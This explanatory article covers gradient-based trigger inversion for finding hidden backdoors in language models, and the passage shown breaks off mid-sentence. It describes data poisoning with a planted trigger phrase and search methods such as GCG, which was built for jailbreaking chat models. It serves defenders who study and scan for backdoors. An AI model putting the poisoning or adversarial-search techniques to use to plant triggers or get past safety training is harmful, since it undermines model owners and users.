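# Gradient-based search for hidden triggers in language models, and why it fails

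## What a hidden trigger is and what a scan tries to recover

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has deliberately put into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular sequence of tokens, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other input. Many organisations download their models or get them from a contractor and never see the training data, so an owner who suspects a backdoor has little to examine except the finished model. One way to examine it is trigger inversion, a search for the input that activates the backdoor. Researchers developed this method on image models, where gradient descent works fairly well. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the main attempts to adapt it to natural language processing (NLP), and later work still uses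 its scanner as a baseline. Trigger inversion is harder on text than on images, partly because of how text enters the model.

### From words to vectors

A token is one unit of text as the model reads it, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. BERT, an early language model from Google, has 30,522, and the largest model examined in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has 151,665. One of that paper's test phrases, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens (Qu, artz, ledger and the colon).

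Each token has an index number, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, a vector of real numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. In their conference talk, Shen and colleagues use the example sentence "She has poor judgements". The tokenizer turns it into the six index numbers 102, 1153, 1144, 2869, 21261 and 1116. The model looks up each one in a table with about 30,000 rows and gets six vectors of 768 numbers each. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding as the lookup. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's position and zeros everywhere else.

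A loss is a number that is small when the model's output agrees with a chosen answer. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. It is 0.01 at a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50%, and 3.0 at 5%. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each adjustable number, and each derivative gives the effect of a very small change in that number. Gradient descent changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights in this way, while trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

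### A harmless example

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Flan-T5-small, a small Google model. They fine-tuned the model on IMDB film reviews to answer "positive" or "negative". For one copy, they poisoned the training data at a rate of 0.5%, adding the phrase "Tell me seriously." to negative reviews and labelling those reviews positive. The attack success rate, the share of inputs on which adding the trigger produces the attacker's chosen output (the target), was 100% on the test set. Accuracy on untouched reviews was 90.9%, against 92% for a copy trained on clean data. An owner without the clean copy would hardly notice this gap of about one point. Nobody is likely to guess the phrase, because it has nothing to do with films or praise.

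Shen and colleagues describe training such a model as minimising the sum of two average losses. The first is computed on clean examples with their correct labels, which keeps the model useful. The second is computed on examples that contain the trigger, with the target as the answer. Training therefore drives the loss of the planted trigger, the exact sequence that the attacker built in, close to zero. A scan tries to find the trigger by searching for this low loss.

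### The search problem

Shen and colleagues assume the defender has the model's weights and 20 clean examples per class, but not the trigger, the target or any poisoned data. Li and colleagues used 50 clean examples and also assumed the defender has no clean model for the same task, since an owner who had one could simply use it. Shen and colleagues did use a clean model to help scan sentiment classifiers, and they set their decision threshold on models they already knew to be clean or backdoored. Those models came from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that built 19,264 models for testing scanners, about half of them with backdoors (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

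With no target to aim at, the defender tries every label in turn. For each label y, the task is to find the token sequence t that minimises

L_inv(t, y) = average over the clean examples x of L( f(x ⊕ t), y )

where f is the model, x ⊕ t is the example with t inserted, and L is the cross-entropy. For the film-review model this means one search for a phrase that makes "positive" as probable as possible across all the clean reviews at once, and another search for "negative". (A model that writes free text has no short list of labels to go through, which makes the problem a good deal worse.)

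Every search returns a best sequence, even on a clean model, so the defender needs a rule for interpreting the losses. Shen and colleagues assume that the true target label in a backdoored model reaches a far lower loss than any other label, and that the best loss in a backdoored model is far lower than the best loss in a clean one. The scan therefore picks the label with the lowest loss and reports a backdoor if that loss is below a threshold.

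This is reasonable, because training has pushed the loss for one label to almost zero on one short sequence and has done nothing similar for the other labels. But ordinary words can mislead a scan, because they also shift a classifier's output. Li and colleagues point out that "magnificent" at the end of a bad review biases the answer toward "positive", without any attacker's involvement. The assumptions also concern the lowest loss that exists, while a scan finds only the lowest loss its search reaches, so a backdoored model looks clean if the search misses the trigger.

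A defender can try every possible trigger only if the trigger is very short. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 150,000³ sequences of three tokens, which is over 3 quadrillion. Testing them all at a million candidates a second would take about a century, and each candidate has to be run on every clean example. Li and colleagues cut one model's vocabulary to the roughly 58,000 tokens of English text, which still leaves almost 200 trillion three-token sequences. The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is. Shen and colleagues searched for ten tokens at a time, which with BERT's vocabulary makes about 7 × 10⁴⁴ possible sequences. The defender therefore needs a guide toward better candidates, and the gradient is the obvious thing to try.

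### Why the gradient works on pixels

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues developed the label-by-label search for images. Their trigger consists of a colour pattern p and a mask m that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, so stamping it on an image x gives (1 − m)·x + m·p. For each label, gradient descent adjusts the pattern and mask together until the model assigns that label to the stamped images, while a penalty keeps the mask small. Attackers want small triggers because large ones attract attention, so an infected label should need an unusually small trigger. The scanner therefore flags a label whose trigger is much smaller than those of the other labels.

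Gradient descent can make progress on images because every point along the way is itself an image. If a step makes a pixel slightly redder, the network processes the new image as it would any other, and the loss changes by about as much as the gradient predicted. Stored images use whole-number brightness levels, usually 0 to 255, but these are ordered and close together, so rounding to the nearest one changes the result very little. Reese and colleagues attribute much of inversion's success on images to the networks being differentiable all the way back to the input, which tokenized language models are not.

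Gradient search can fail even on images, where pixel values can change smoothly. Tao, Shen and colleagues found in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* that the search in *Neural Cleanse* gets stuck in local optima, places where every small step raises the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. In one test on ImageNet, a large photo collection, that search produced a 27,000-pixel patch that worked on 28% of the images, while their own search found an 822-pixel patch that worked on 70%. Searching for triggers in text adds a different kind of difficulty.

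### Where the gradient stops in text

From the embeddings onward, a language model's loss is differentiable, as it is in an image network. One backward pass gives the token gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's embedding or its one-hot vector. Shen and colleagues give two reasons why the full path from trigger to loss is not differentiable. The defender is optimising a choice from a finite list, and the lookup in the embedding table stops the gradient from reaching that choice. A derivative with respect to the index number would need values between row 1153 and row 1154, and the table has none. Comparing the two rows wouldn't help either, since neighbouring numbers need not belong to related words.

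If gradient descent runs on the embedding itself instead of the token index, the search immediately moves away from real tokens. BERT's vocabulary occupies 30,522 isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, and a small step from any of them gives a vector that matches no token, so nobody can type it. The loss at such a vector is also poor evidence about nearby tokens. During training the model receives only the vectors of real tokens, so its behaviour elsewhere is, according to Shen and colleagues, largely undefined. Their scanner repeatedly found vectors that had a very small loss but corresponded to no token.

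Reese and colleagues describe a text model as "not even continuous". The network itself is continuous, but the loss is not if a search lets a vector move freely and rounds it to the nearest token before each run of the model. As a function of the free vector, the loss stays flat while the nearest token stays the same and jumps where another token becomes the nearest. The gradient is zero on the flat parts and gives no information about the jumps, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. A search can get around this by staying on real tokens and using the token gradient to guess which token change would lower the loss. Or it can move between tokens and deal with the rounding later, as Shen and colleagues do with a temperature setting that gradually forces a mixture of tokens toward a single one.

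### What counts as success

People use "finding the backdoor" to mean three very different results. A scan may correctly determine whether the model has a backdoor, produce a working trigger (any sequence that sets the backdoor off), or recover the planted trigger token for token.

A scanner can judge whether a model has a backdoor without recovering the trigger. PICCOLO, a TrojAI scanner from Shen's group at Purdue University, produces a list of likely trigger words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, without trying to recover the exact phrase. Reese and colleagues report that it scores about 0.9 ROC-AUC on 3,839 models and two further attacks, meaning PICCOLO rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about nine times in ten.

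In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, competitors were much better at finding triggers that worked than at recovering the planted ones (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). The organisers hid 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. They gave participants all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked them to find the triggers for the other 80. One score measured how well a proposed trigger made the model produce the target text, and another, recall, measured how closely the proposals matched the planted triggers. The paper reports a best recall of around 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what one gets by sampling random sentences that resemble the known triggers. Competitors had the advantage of knowing the target texts, which a defender normally doesn't know.

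It may be impossible to close that gap completely. Khilar suggests that fine-tuning a model to respond to one trigger plausibly makes it respond to close variants too. If so, the model's behaviour would not single out one string, and recovering the exact trigger would be an ill-posed problem. Wang and colleagues expected something similar for images, where the smallest patch that activates the backdoor can differ from the attacker's.

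How much this matters depends on what the owner wants to do. To reject a model, the owner needs only a verdict. To repair one, a working trigger is often enough. When Shen and colleagues retrained backdoored sentiment classifiers on examples that carried the recovered trigger and the correct label, the attack success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.05. The owner needs the planted tokens, or something very close to them, to catch an attacker who types the phrase into a live system or to find the poisoned examples in a training set.

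A sequence with a high attack success rate may still be a false trigger, meaning that it would also push a clean model's output toward the target. Trigger inversion therefore overlaps with older research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a clean model err. The two fields use many of the same methods. Two of the four baselines in Shen and colleagues' experiments were methods for attacking clean text classifiers, which they adapted by letting the search use the whole vocabulary.

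Wang and colleagues distinguished backdoors from adversarial attacks on two grounds. A backdoor's trigger works on arbitrary inputs rather than only one particular image, and a backdoor requires tampering with the model. Only the second distinction holds in general, because some adversarial perturbations, known as universal ones, also work across many inputs. Reese and colleagues concede that these perturbations and triggers look very similar in a model's behaviour. For example, Tao and colleagues found an 822-pixel patch that made a model classify sea turtles as kangaroos, although the model had been trained normally, without tampering.

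An attacker needs only to find such an input, but a defender must also show that it works because someone tampered with the model. The only way to show this is to compare it with results for other labels or clean models. TrojAI's test team tried to make that comparison easier by training its models to resist adversarial examples, but false positives remained a major problem throughout the programme.

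## Swapping tokens by following the gradient

A trigger search can stay within the real vocabulary by keeping a complete sequence at all times and replacing one token after another. With BERT's vocabulary, a ten-token sequence allows about 305,000 single replacements. To find the best one by trial, a defender would have to run the model on every clean example for each replacement. The token gradient gives a rough estimate of every replacement's effect after a single backward pass. The search methods in this family all use that estimate and differ mostly in how much they rely on it.

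### Estimating every swap at once

Take one position in the trigger. Let e be the embedding of the token that stands there now, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e. The estimate is

L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · g

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation. It treats the loss as a straight slope that continues from e all the way to e′, which is nearly exact for a tiny step. The step from one token to another is not tiny, and most of the method's troubles come from that.

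The calculation takes little compute because g does not depend on the replacement. One forward and one backward pass give g for every position in the trigger. Multiplying the embedding table by the g for one position gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Since e · g is the same for every replacement, ranking the tokens by e′ · g alone gives the same order. e′ · g is also the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's entry in the one-hot vector, which is why some papers describe the method using embeddings and others using one-hot vectors. If the trigger has to work on many examples, the defender averages g over them.

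### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the estimate to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. To make a clean model give a wrong answer, it picks the character swap with the largest predicted increase in the loss on the correct answer. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news story about Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. A trigger search instead picks the swap with the largest predicted decrease in the loss for the target.

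To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the best few sequences of edits at each stage. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted effects of its edits, without running the model on the competing swaps to compare their actual losses. With b sequences in the beam and r changes to make, the search takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible change would multiply that by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. The estimates worked well for characters. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label, and it did far more damage than trying random characters.

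HotFlip edits one text at a time. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) searches for a short sequence that produces a chosen output on any input. This is the same problem as trigger inversion, except that the models had no backdoor. The method, usually called UAT, starts from a filler such as "the the the" and averages the gradient over a batch of examples. It then works through the positions from left to right, takes the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss at each one, and runs the model to find which of them gives the lowest actual loss. Testing several candidates gave much better results than accepting the top estimate. Wallace and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, taking a small step in embedding space and moving to the nearest token, but it converged more slowly.

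In one experiment, UAT found the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a backdoor scan, that phrase would be a false trigger. Shen and colleagues later used UAT as a baseline on TrojAI's models.

When tokens are pieces of words, a new token can join up with its neighbours once the sequence becomes text, and the tokenizer then splits the text differently. Wallace and colleagues therefore converted the trigger to text and tokenized it again after each swap, though the problem rarely affected the search with triggers of three to six tokens.

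In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used gradients to study what language models learn before fine-tuning, rather than to attack them. They searched for words that, when placed after a film review, make the model fill in a blank with a word that matches the review's sentiment. The best prompt they found for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which gave 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. AutoPrompt works on one position at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist k tokens (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments), then runs the model with each one. It draws the shortlist from one batch of examples, tests it on another, and returns the prompt that did best on withheld data. Using separate batches guards against swaps that help only on the examples used to shortlist them, a real danger for a defender with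 20 clean examples per class.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed for attacks on chat models, differs from AutoPrompt in one respect. AutoPrompt settles on a position first and then looks for a token to put there, while GCG lets swaps at all positions compete. Applied to a scan for one target label, with their settings, it goes as follows:

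1. Start from any sequence of 20 tokens.
2. Run the model forward and backward once on the clean examples with the sequence inserted, and compute the average gradient at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest predicted decrease in the loss.
4. Build 512 candidate sequences. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
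5. Run the model forward on all 512 candidates and compute their true losses.
6. Keep the candidate with the lowest true loss, return to step 2, and stop after 500 rounds.

The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, so each round tests about a tenth of them. Step 5 uses most of the compute. Over 500 rounds, it takes 256,000 forward passes for a single example, and a scan that averages the loss over 20 clean examples needs 5.1 million for each label it tries. A small classifier can process that many short inputs in batches, but a large language model needs considerable compute to do so.

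Zou and colleagues compared GCG and AutoPrompt at the same number of forward passes per round. The task was to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce a given string exactly. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%, a surprisingly large difference for such a small change in method. A plausible reason is that most positions have no useful swap at any given moment, and AutoPrompt tries swaps at only one position per round.

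As published, step 6 accepts the best of the 512 candidates even when all of them are worse than the current sequence. This sometimes helps the search escape a dead end, but it means a scanner should also store the best sequence found so far.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding is a single number. The current token lies at 0, two other tokens lie at 1 and 4, and the loss is (x − 1)². At 0 the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. Multiplying the gradient by each step gives the predicted changes:

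| Replacement | Predicted change | True change | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token at 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Token at 4 | −8 | +8 | 9 |

The estimate ranks the token at 4 first because it uses only the slope at 0. That token is actually the worst choice available, since the loss reaches its minimum at 1 and then rises. The estimate leaves out a term of approximately ½(e′ − e)ᵀH(e′ − e), where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Here H is 2, so the error equals the step squared, which is 1 for the near token and 16 for the far one. Because the predicted gain grows in proportion to distance, ranking by it favours distant tokens, for which the prediction is least reliable because the error grows with the square of the distance.

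Measuring the true loss corrects the mistake if both tokens are on the shortlist. Running the model on each gives losses of 0 and 9, so the search moves to the token at 1, which has the lower loss.

With room for only one token on the shortlist, GCG tests the token at 4 and moves there. The gradient at 4 is 6, which predicts a loss change of −24 for moving to 0 and −18 for moving to 1, so the search returns to 0. It then alternates between 0 and 4 forever and never tests the token at 1, whose loss is zero. A stricter version that never accepts a higher loss stays at 0 and also never tests the token at 1.

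The same thing can happen in a real vocabulary to a good token that ranks 257th at its position. A longer shortlist would include it, but the search would then be less likely to test any particular token unless the defender also ran more forward passes. At Zou and colleagues' settings, a shortlisted swap has roughly a 10% chance of being tested in each round. If the shortlist grew to all of BERT's vocabulary, that chance would fall below 0.1%, and the method would amount to random search.

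Pairs of tokens that help only together are a harder problem, since checking the true loss does nothing for them. Imagine that the loss is 1 at the start, 2 after either of two swaps alone, and 0 after both. Each single swap really is harmful, so an accurate measurement steers the search away from a solution two swaps away. GCG's habit of accepting a worse sequence can save it here, but only if every other candidate in that round is worse still. Testing pairs directly is expensive. Twenty positions make 190 pairs of positions, and with 256 shortlisted tokens at each there are about 12.5 million double swaps per round. (A backdoor whose loss stays flat until the whole trigger is present is the extreme case.)

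### How well the gradient predicts real changes

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, directly measured how often the estimate is misleading in a real model. They wanted to understand the inside of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They took directions in its activations that tend to correspond to one concept each, which they call latents, and searched for the text that activates a given latent most strongly. Some latents respond to only one token in the whole vocabulary, so finding it is much like finding a one-token trigger.

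They revisited earlier GCG runs for 50 latents and generated new swaps at the points those runs had passed through. Some swaps came from the gradient's 1,024 top-ranked tokens, some from the model's predictions of likely words, and some at random from the whole vocabulary. They recorded the gradient rank of every swap that actually improved the result.

Within the top 1,024, the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the largest improvements were disproportionately in the best ranks. Among the random tokens, better-ranked ones helped more often, so the gradient does carry information about the vocabulary as a whole. But it gave middling ranks to many helpful swaps that came from the model's own predictions, and it ranked another group of them near the very bottom, where Cardoso and colleagues found mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

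These findings suggest using the gradient as a coarse filter, because it is useful for cutting a huge vocabulary down to a thousand tokens but poor at ordering those thousand. GCG's random draw from the shortlist fits this fairly well, although the concentration of large gains suggests drawing the top few tokens more often. The gradient also undervalues punctuation, which matters for a scanner because an attacker may well plant a trigger that contains some. However, the measurement comes from a model without a backdoor, and training on a planted trigger may change the loss around it.

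The results also depend heavily on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the final results typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation they could find in ordinary text. Starting from text the model had written beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model has no trigger, and a defender should try several different starting texts.

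Running a search without the gradient shows what the gradient contributes. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) describes a greedy random search that cycles through the positions, draws replacement tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, measures their true losses and keeps the best. The paper uses this search as a deliberately minimal baseline, because if even random replacement finds an input that produces some behaviour, such inputs must be easy to find. A scan for triggers could use the same baseline to test its gradient. If random candidates reach the same loss as gradient-chosen ones in the same number of forward passes, the result is due to the loss check rather than the gradient.

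### What GCG's successors changed

Much of the work on GCG since 2023 comes from research on jailbreaks, inputs that get a chat model to ignore its safety training, but improvements to the search carry over to other targets. Several of these improvements address GCG's preference for distant tokens. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that GCG's score mixes the direction of a step with its length, so their method first selects tokens that lie in the right direction and only then considers how far away they are. That would not help in the one-number example, where both tokens lie in exactly the right direction but one is too far away.

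Limiting the predicted gain does help there. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes a search, for a harmless purpose, for pairs of tokens that a model represents with a chosen degree of similarity. In the models' earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss. The researchers suspected that the steps were too large, so they excluded tokens whose gradient exceeded a bound. Whenever a step failed to lower the loss enough, they rejected it and cut the bound to a fifth of its value. In the example, with a starting bound of 10, this rule would try the token at 4, reject it, cut the bound to 2 and find the token at 1.

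ARCA, an older search method from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), averages estimates computed from several random tokens in the same position, rather than relying only on the gradient at the current token. In the example, the gradients at 0, 1 and 4 are −2, 0 and 6. Their average is positive, so it correctly ranks the token at 1 ahead of the token at 4.

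*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the search a way to reach good tokens that miss the shortlist. If no shortlisted swap lowers the loss, the search moves on to the next tier of the ranking instead of testing the same tokens again. This would also have freed the search that was stuck alternating between 0 and 4. The change adds no computation while the search is making progress, but the search must still go through many tiers to reach a token near the bottom of the ranking.

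ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues' own method, finds such tokens differently. On average, half of its rounds use GCG's gradient swaps, and the other half use tokens to which the model assigns high probability in that position. It starts with a beam search that needs no gradient, and it keeps three separate groups of sequences so that one early success does not crowd out the rest. It found a stronger activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 latents. However, GCG tested only 32 candidates per round for each of its six sequences in this comparison, versus Zou and colleagues' 512, so the margin might shrink if GCG tested more.

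Xu and colleagues describe two further changes to how the search moves. MAC carries over part of the gradient from earlier rounds to steady the search. I-GCG can change several positions in one round, so it has some chance of finding tokens that work only in combination.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) removes the backward pass from GCG. A separate predictor estimates the gradient from the model's internal activations during the forward pass, and the rest of GCG stays the same. The estimate does not have to be exact, because GCG still chooses the swap by its true loss. Each round has 512 forward passes, so saving one backward pass makes little difference to the total time. The method is more useful for searches that test few candidates.

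Jailbreak results make it hard to tell which of these methods searches best, because many different inputs can jailbreak a model and a method may succeed by exploiting the meaning of the request. *Claudini* (2026) removes that shortcut by requiring the search to make a model produce a random sequence of tokens. A variant of I-GCG was the strongest of 33 earlier methods on this test. AI agents that started from all 33 methods and their results then developed better ones. When agents started from GCG alone, with internet access, Claude Opus 4.6 found an existing method online that uses a small model to help the search, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

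### Recovering planted triggers with swaps

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a scanner for backdoored models, uses HotFlip's step for defence. The paper covers general-purpose models such as BERT that an attacker has tampered with before users fine-tune them for their own tasks. The attacker does not know what labels those tasks will have, so the backdoor ties each trigger to a fixed output vector instead. The defender has no target label and does not know the vector.

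Patronus therefore uses a loss that compares outputs and doesn't require a target. In a backdoored BERT, texts that contained the same trigger had almost identical output vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Their similarity to the same texts without the trigger was 0.08. In a clean BERT, the similarity between texts with and without the trigger was 0.97, since one odd word changes the output very little.

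The scanner inserts each of eight candidate triggers into clean texts, which gives nine groups of texts including the unmodified ones. Its loss is low when outputs within each group are close together and outputs from different groups are far apart. The gradient of this loss scores every possible replacement for each candidate, as in HotFlip. After each search, Patronus checks whether outputs have a similarity below 0.4 between texts with and without the trigger, and above 0.9 among texts that contain it. It then removes the triggers it has found from the vocabulary and searches again.

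Zhao and colleagues planted six triggers in each of 180 models. After five rounds, Patronus had recovered 98.9% to 100% of the single-token triggers, depending on the attack. This version of the search keeps several combinations of candidates in a beam and took 12 to 32 hours for 30 models. A greedy version, which updates each candidate on its own, took at most four and a half hours and recovered 89% to 94%.

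Words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, such as "pulchritude", were harder to find. Replacing the pieces separately produces invalid combinations, so Patronus chooses whole words from a list of 7,000, a method borrowed from PICCOLO. This turns several dependent choices into one, but the search cannot find a planted word that is not on the list. Recall was between 77% and 86% with beam search and as low as 59% with the greedy version. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the backdoor's effect being spread over several tokens, which leaves no single position with a clear gradient.

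Patronus flagged none of the 15 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 18% of clean models would still pass this test about one time in 20. In the backdoored models, the attacker had planted only 52.5% of the triggers that Patronus flagged. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to planting several triggers at once, which makes the model respond to other words in a similar way. If so, those words also work as triggers, even though nobody planted them.

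The extra triggers did not prevent a repair. Fine-tuning on correctly labeled film reviews that contained the recovered triggers reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 7.7%, about the same as the 8.0% measured on a clean model. The flagged tokens are less useful as a blocklist for live inputs, because 59% of the single tokens were not planted and some of them may be common in ordinary text.

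Longer sequences are much harder to recover exactly. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested whether GCG, ARCA and several other methods could reconstruct random inputs of one to ten tokens from the output of a 33-million-parameter model. The searches could use the model's full output probabilities, which is far more information than a defender has about a hidden trigger, but the best of the earlier methods recovered only about a fifth of the inputs. Skapars and colleagues recovered 79.5% with a method that applies gradient descent to weighted mixtures of tokens instead of swapping tokens.

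## Searching between the tokens and rounding back

Swapping one whole token for another is a large jump, and the gradient is poor at predicting how large jumps change the loss. The alternative, called a relaxation, is to let each position in the trigger hold a mixture of tokens, say 60% of one and 40% of another, and adjust the shares in small steps, whose effects the gradient predicts well. A real trigger can't contain mixtures, so the defender has to round each one to a single token, which often undoes the reduction in loss.

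### The space of mixtures

Shen and colleagues write the vector at one trigger position as

v = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₚeₚ, where every αⱼ ≥ 0 and all the αⱼ add up to 1

Here eⱼ is the embedding of token j, αⱼ is its weight and p is the size of the vocabulary. The set of all such vectors is the convex hull of the embeddings. With two tokens, it is the line segment between their embeddings, and with three it is a triangle. A real token corresponds to one-hot weights.

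Gradient descent on the weights themselves would soon make some of them negative. The search therefore adjusts a score wⱼ for each token, which can be any number, and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ) / (exp(w₁) + … + exp(wₚ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. No weight reaches zero, so even a lopsided mixture needs rounding, usually to the token with the largest weight.

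If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v, the chain rule gives the gradient for each score:

∂L/∂wⱼ = αⱼ (eⱼ − v) · g

The part after αⱼ is HotFlip's estimate, with the mixture in place of the current token. Here the search uses the estimate only for a small step that changes all positions at once, then computes a new gradient. But because the estimate is multiplied by αⱼ, a token whose weight has fallen close to zero gets almost no gradient, however good it is, and the search has difficulty bringing it back.

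A large weight on a token is also weak evidence that the token caused the low loss. A mixture of tokens can vary in 30,521 independent ways in BERT, but BERT's embeddings have only 768 dimensions, so infinitely many mixtures produce the same vector, and the model receives only that vector.

### Low loss where there is no token

Suppose again that each embedding is a single number. Token A lies at −1, token B lies at 1, and the loss for the target label is 0.01 + 2.99x². Mixing the two tokens gives these results:

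| Share of A | Share of B | Loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 88% |
| 75% | 25% | 0.76 | 47% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.92 | 15% |
| 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 5% |

Gradient descent moves to the even mixture of A and B and stays there. Rounding then gives A or B, and either one produces the target only 5% of the time. Training never corrected the low loss at the mixture because no token lies there. A clean model can have a low-loss point like this as easily as a backdoored one.

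Real models have many low-loss mixtures that don't correspond to any trigger. When Shen and colleagues ran the plain mixture search on sentiment classifiers, it reached extremely small losses in both clean and backdoored models. A scanner that judges the mixture's loss will therefore flag clean models, while one that judges the loss after rounding to real tokens will miss backdoors. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, gives an example from a TrojAI model with the trigger "immensity". A search over free embeddings found a vector that flipped all 20 test sentences to the target label, but the nearest word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

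*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) explains why the nearest text can be misleading. Rounding to the nearest token assigns a region of space to each token, so infinitely many vectors round to the same text. A model can respond very differently to vectors in the same region, and the paper found that the mismatch between vector and text was stronger in deeper models.

### Penalising mixtures

One remedy is to charge the search for mixing. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread:

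H = −(α₁ ln α₁ + α₂ ln α₂ + … + αₚ ln αₚ)

A mixture's entropy is 0 for a single token, 0.69 for an even mixture of two, and 10.3 for an even mixture of BERT's whole vocabulary. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used entropy as a penalty in ASCC, a method for protecting classifiers from attackers who replace words with synonyms. ASCC searches for the most harmful mixture of each word's synonyms and trains the classifier to withstand it. The penalty moved the mixtures close to real words. It also made the training more effective, raising one film-review classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.6% without the penalty to 75.7% with a penalty weight of 10.

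In the example with A and B, a penalty weight of 10 raises the total loss of the even mixture from 0.01 to 6.94, while the loss for A alone stays at 3.00. The search now ends on A or B, both of which are wrong. Suppose the vocabulary also contains a planted trigger, C, with a loss of 0.01. The search cannot reach it, because by then C's weight and gradient are both almost zero. A penalty weight of 1 is too weak to push the search out of the even mixture, whose total loss is then 0.70, still well below 3.00.

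Shen and colleagues saw the same thing when they adapted ASCC to scan a backdoored question-answering model. The loss quickly fell very low, and then the penalty forced the search onto real tokens with a high loss. On all six sets of TrojAI models they tested, ASCC detected backdoors less accurately than UAT, the older token-swapping method. The gap was widest on the test models that label names in text, where ASCC scored 68.6% and UAT 89.7%.

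Dong and colleagues had an easier problem than trigger search. They mixed around ten synonyms per word, whereas a trigger search mixes more than 30,000 unrelated tokens. They also trained their classifiers on the mixtures, which gave the models a defined behaviour between the words, and a defender scanning a finished model can't rely on that.

### Rounding at every step

Another approach is to compute the gradient only at real tokens. The obvious version takes a small step, rounds to the nearest token and repeats, but it can easily get stuck. In the earlier example, with tokens at 0, 1 and 4 and a loss of (x − 1)², a search starting at 0 with a step size of 0.1 moves to 0.2, rounds back to 0, and repeats this forever.

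PEZ, the method in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), keeps the unrounded number as well. It computes the gradient at the nearest token but applies the step to the unrounded number, an approach borrowed from methods for training networks with rounded weights. The steps now add up, moving the number from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. The nearest token is then the one at 1, which has zero loss.

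PEZ never runs the model on the even mixture of A and B, so it can't misidentify that mixture as a trigger. But the gradient at each of these tokens points toward the other, so PEZ alternates between them, recording a loss of 3.00 every time, and won't reach C unless something other than these gradients moves it there.

Wen and colleagues built PEZ to write prompts, and in one test they used it to find eight tokens that make an image generator reproduce a given picture. On three of four image collections, these prompts worked almost as well as those from a tool that used about 77 tokens and a large bank of keywords. But many different prompts can describe the same picture, while a backdoor may respond to only one phrase and its close variants.

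### Adding noise to the mixture

The even mixture of A and B works only if the shares are about right. GBDA, a method from Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, makes such precise blends unattractive by adding random noise to the scores at every step:

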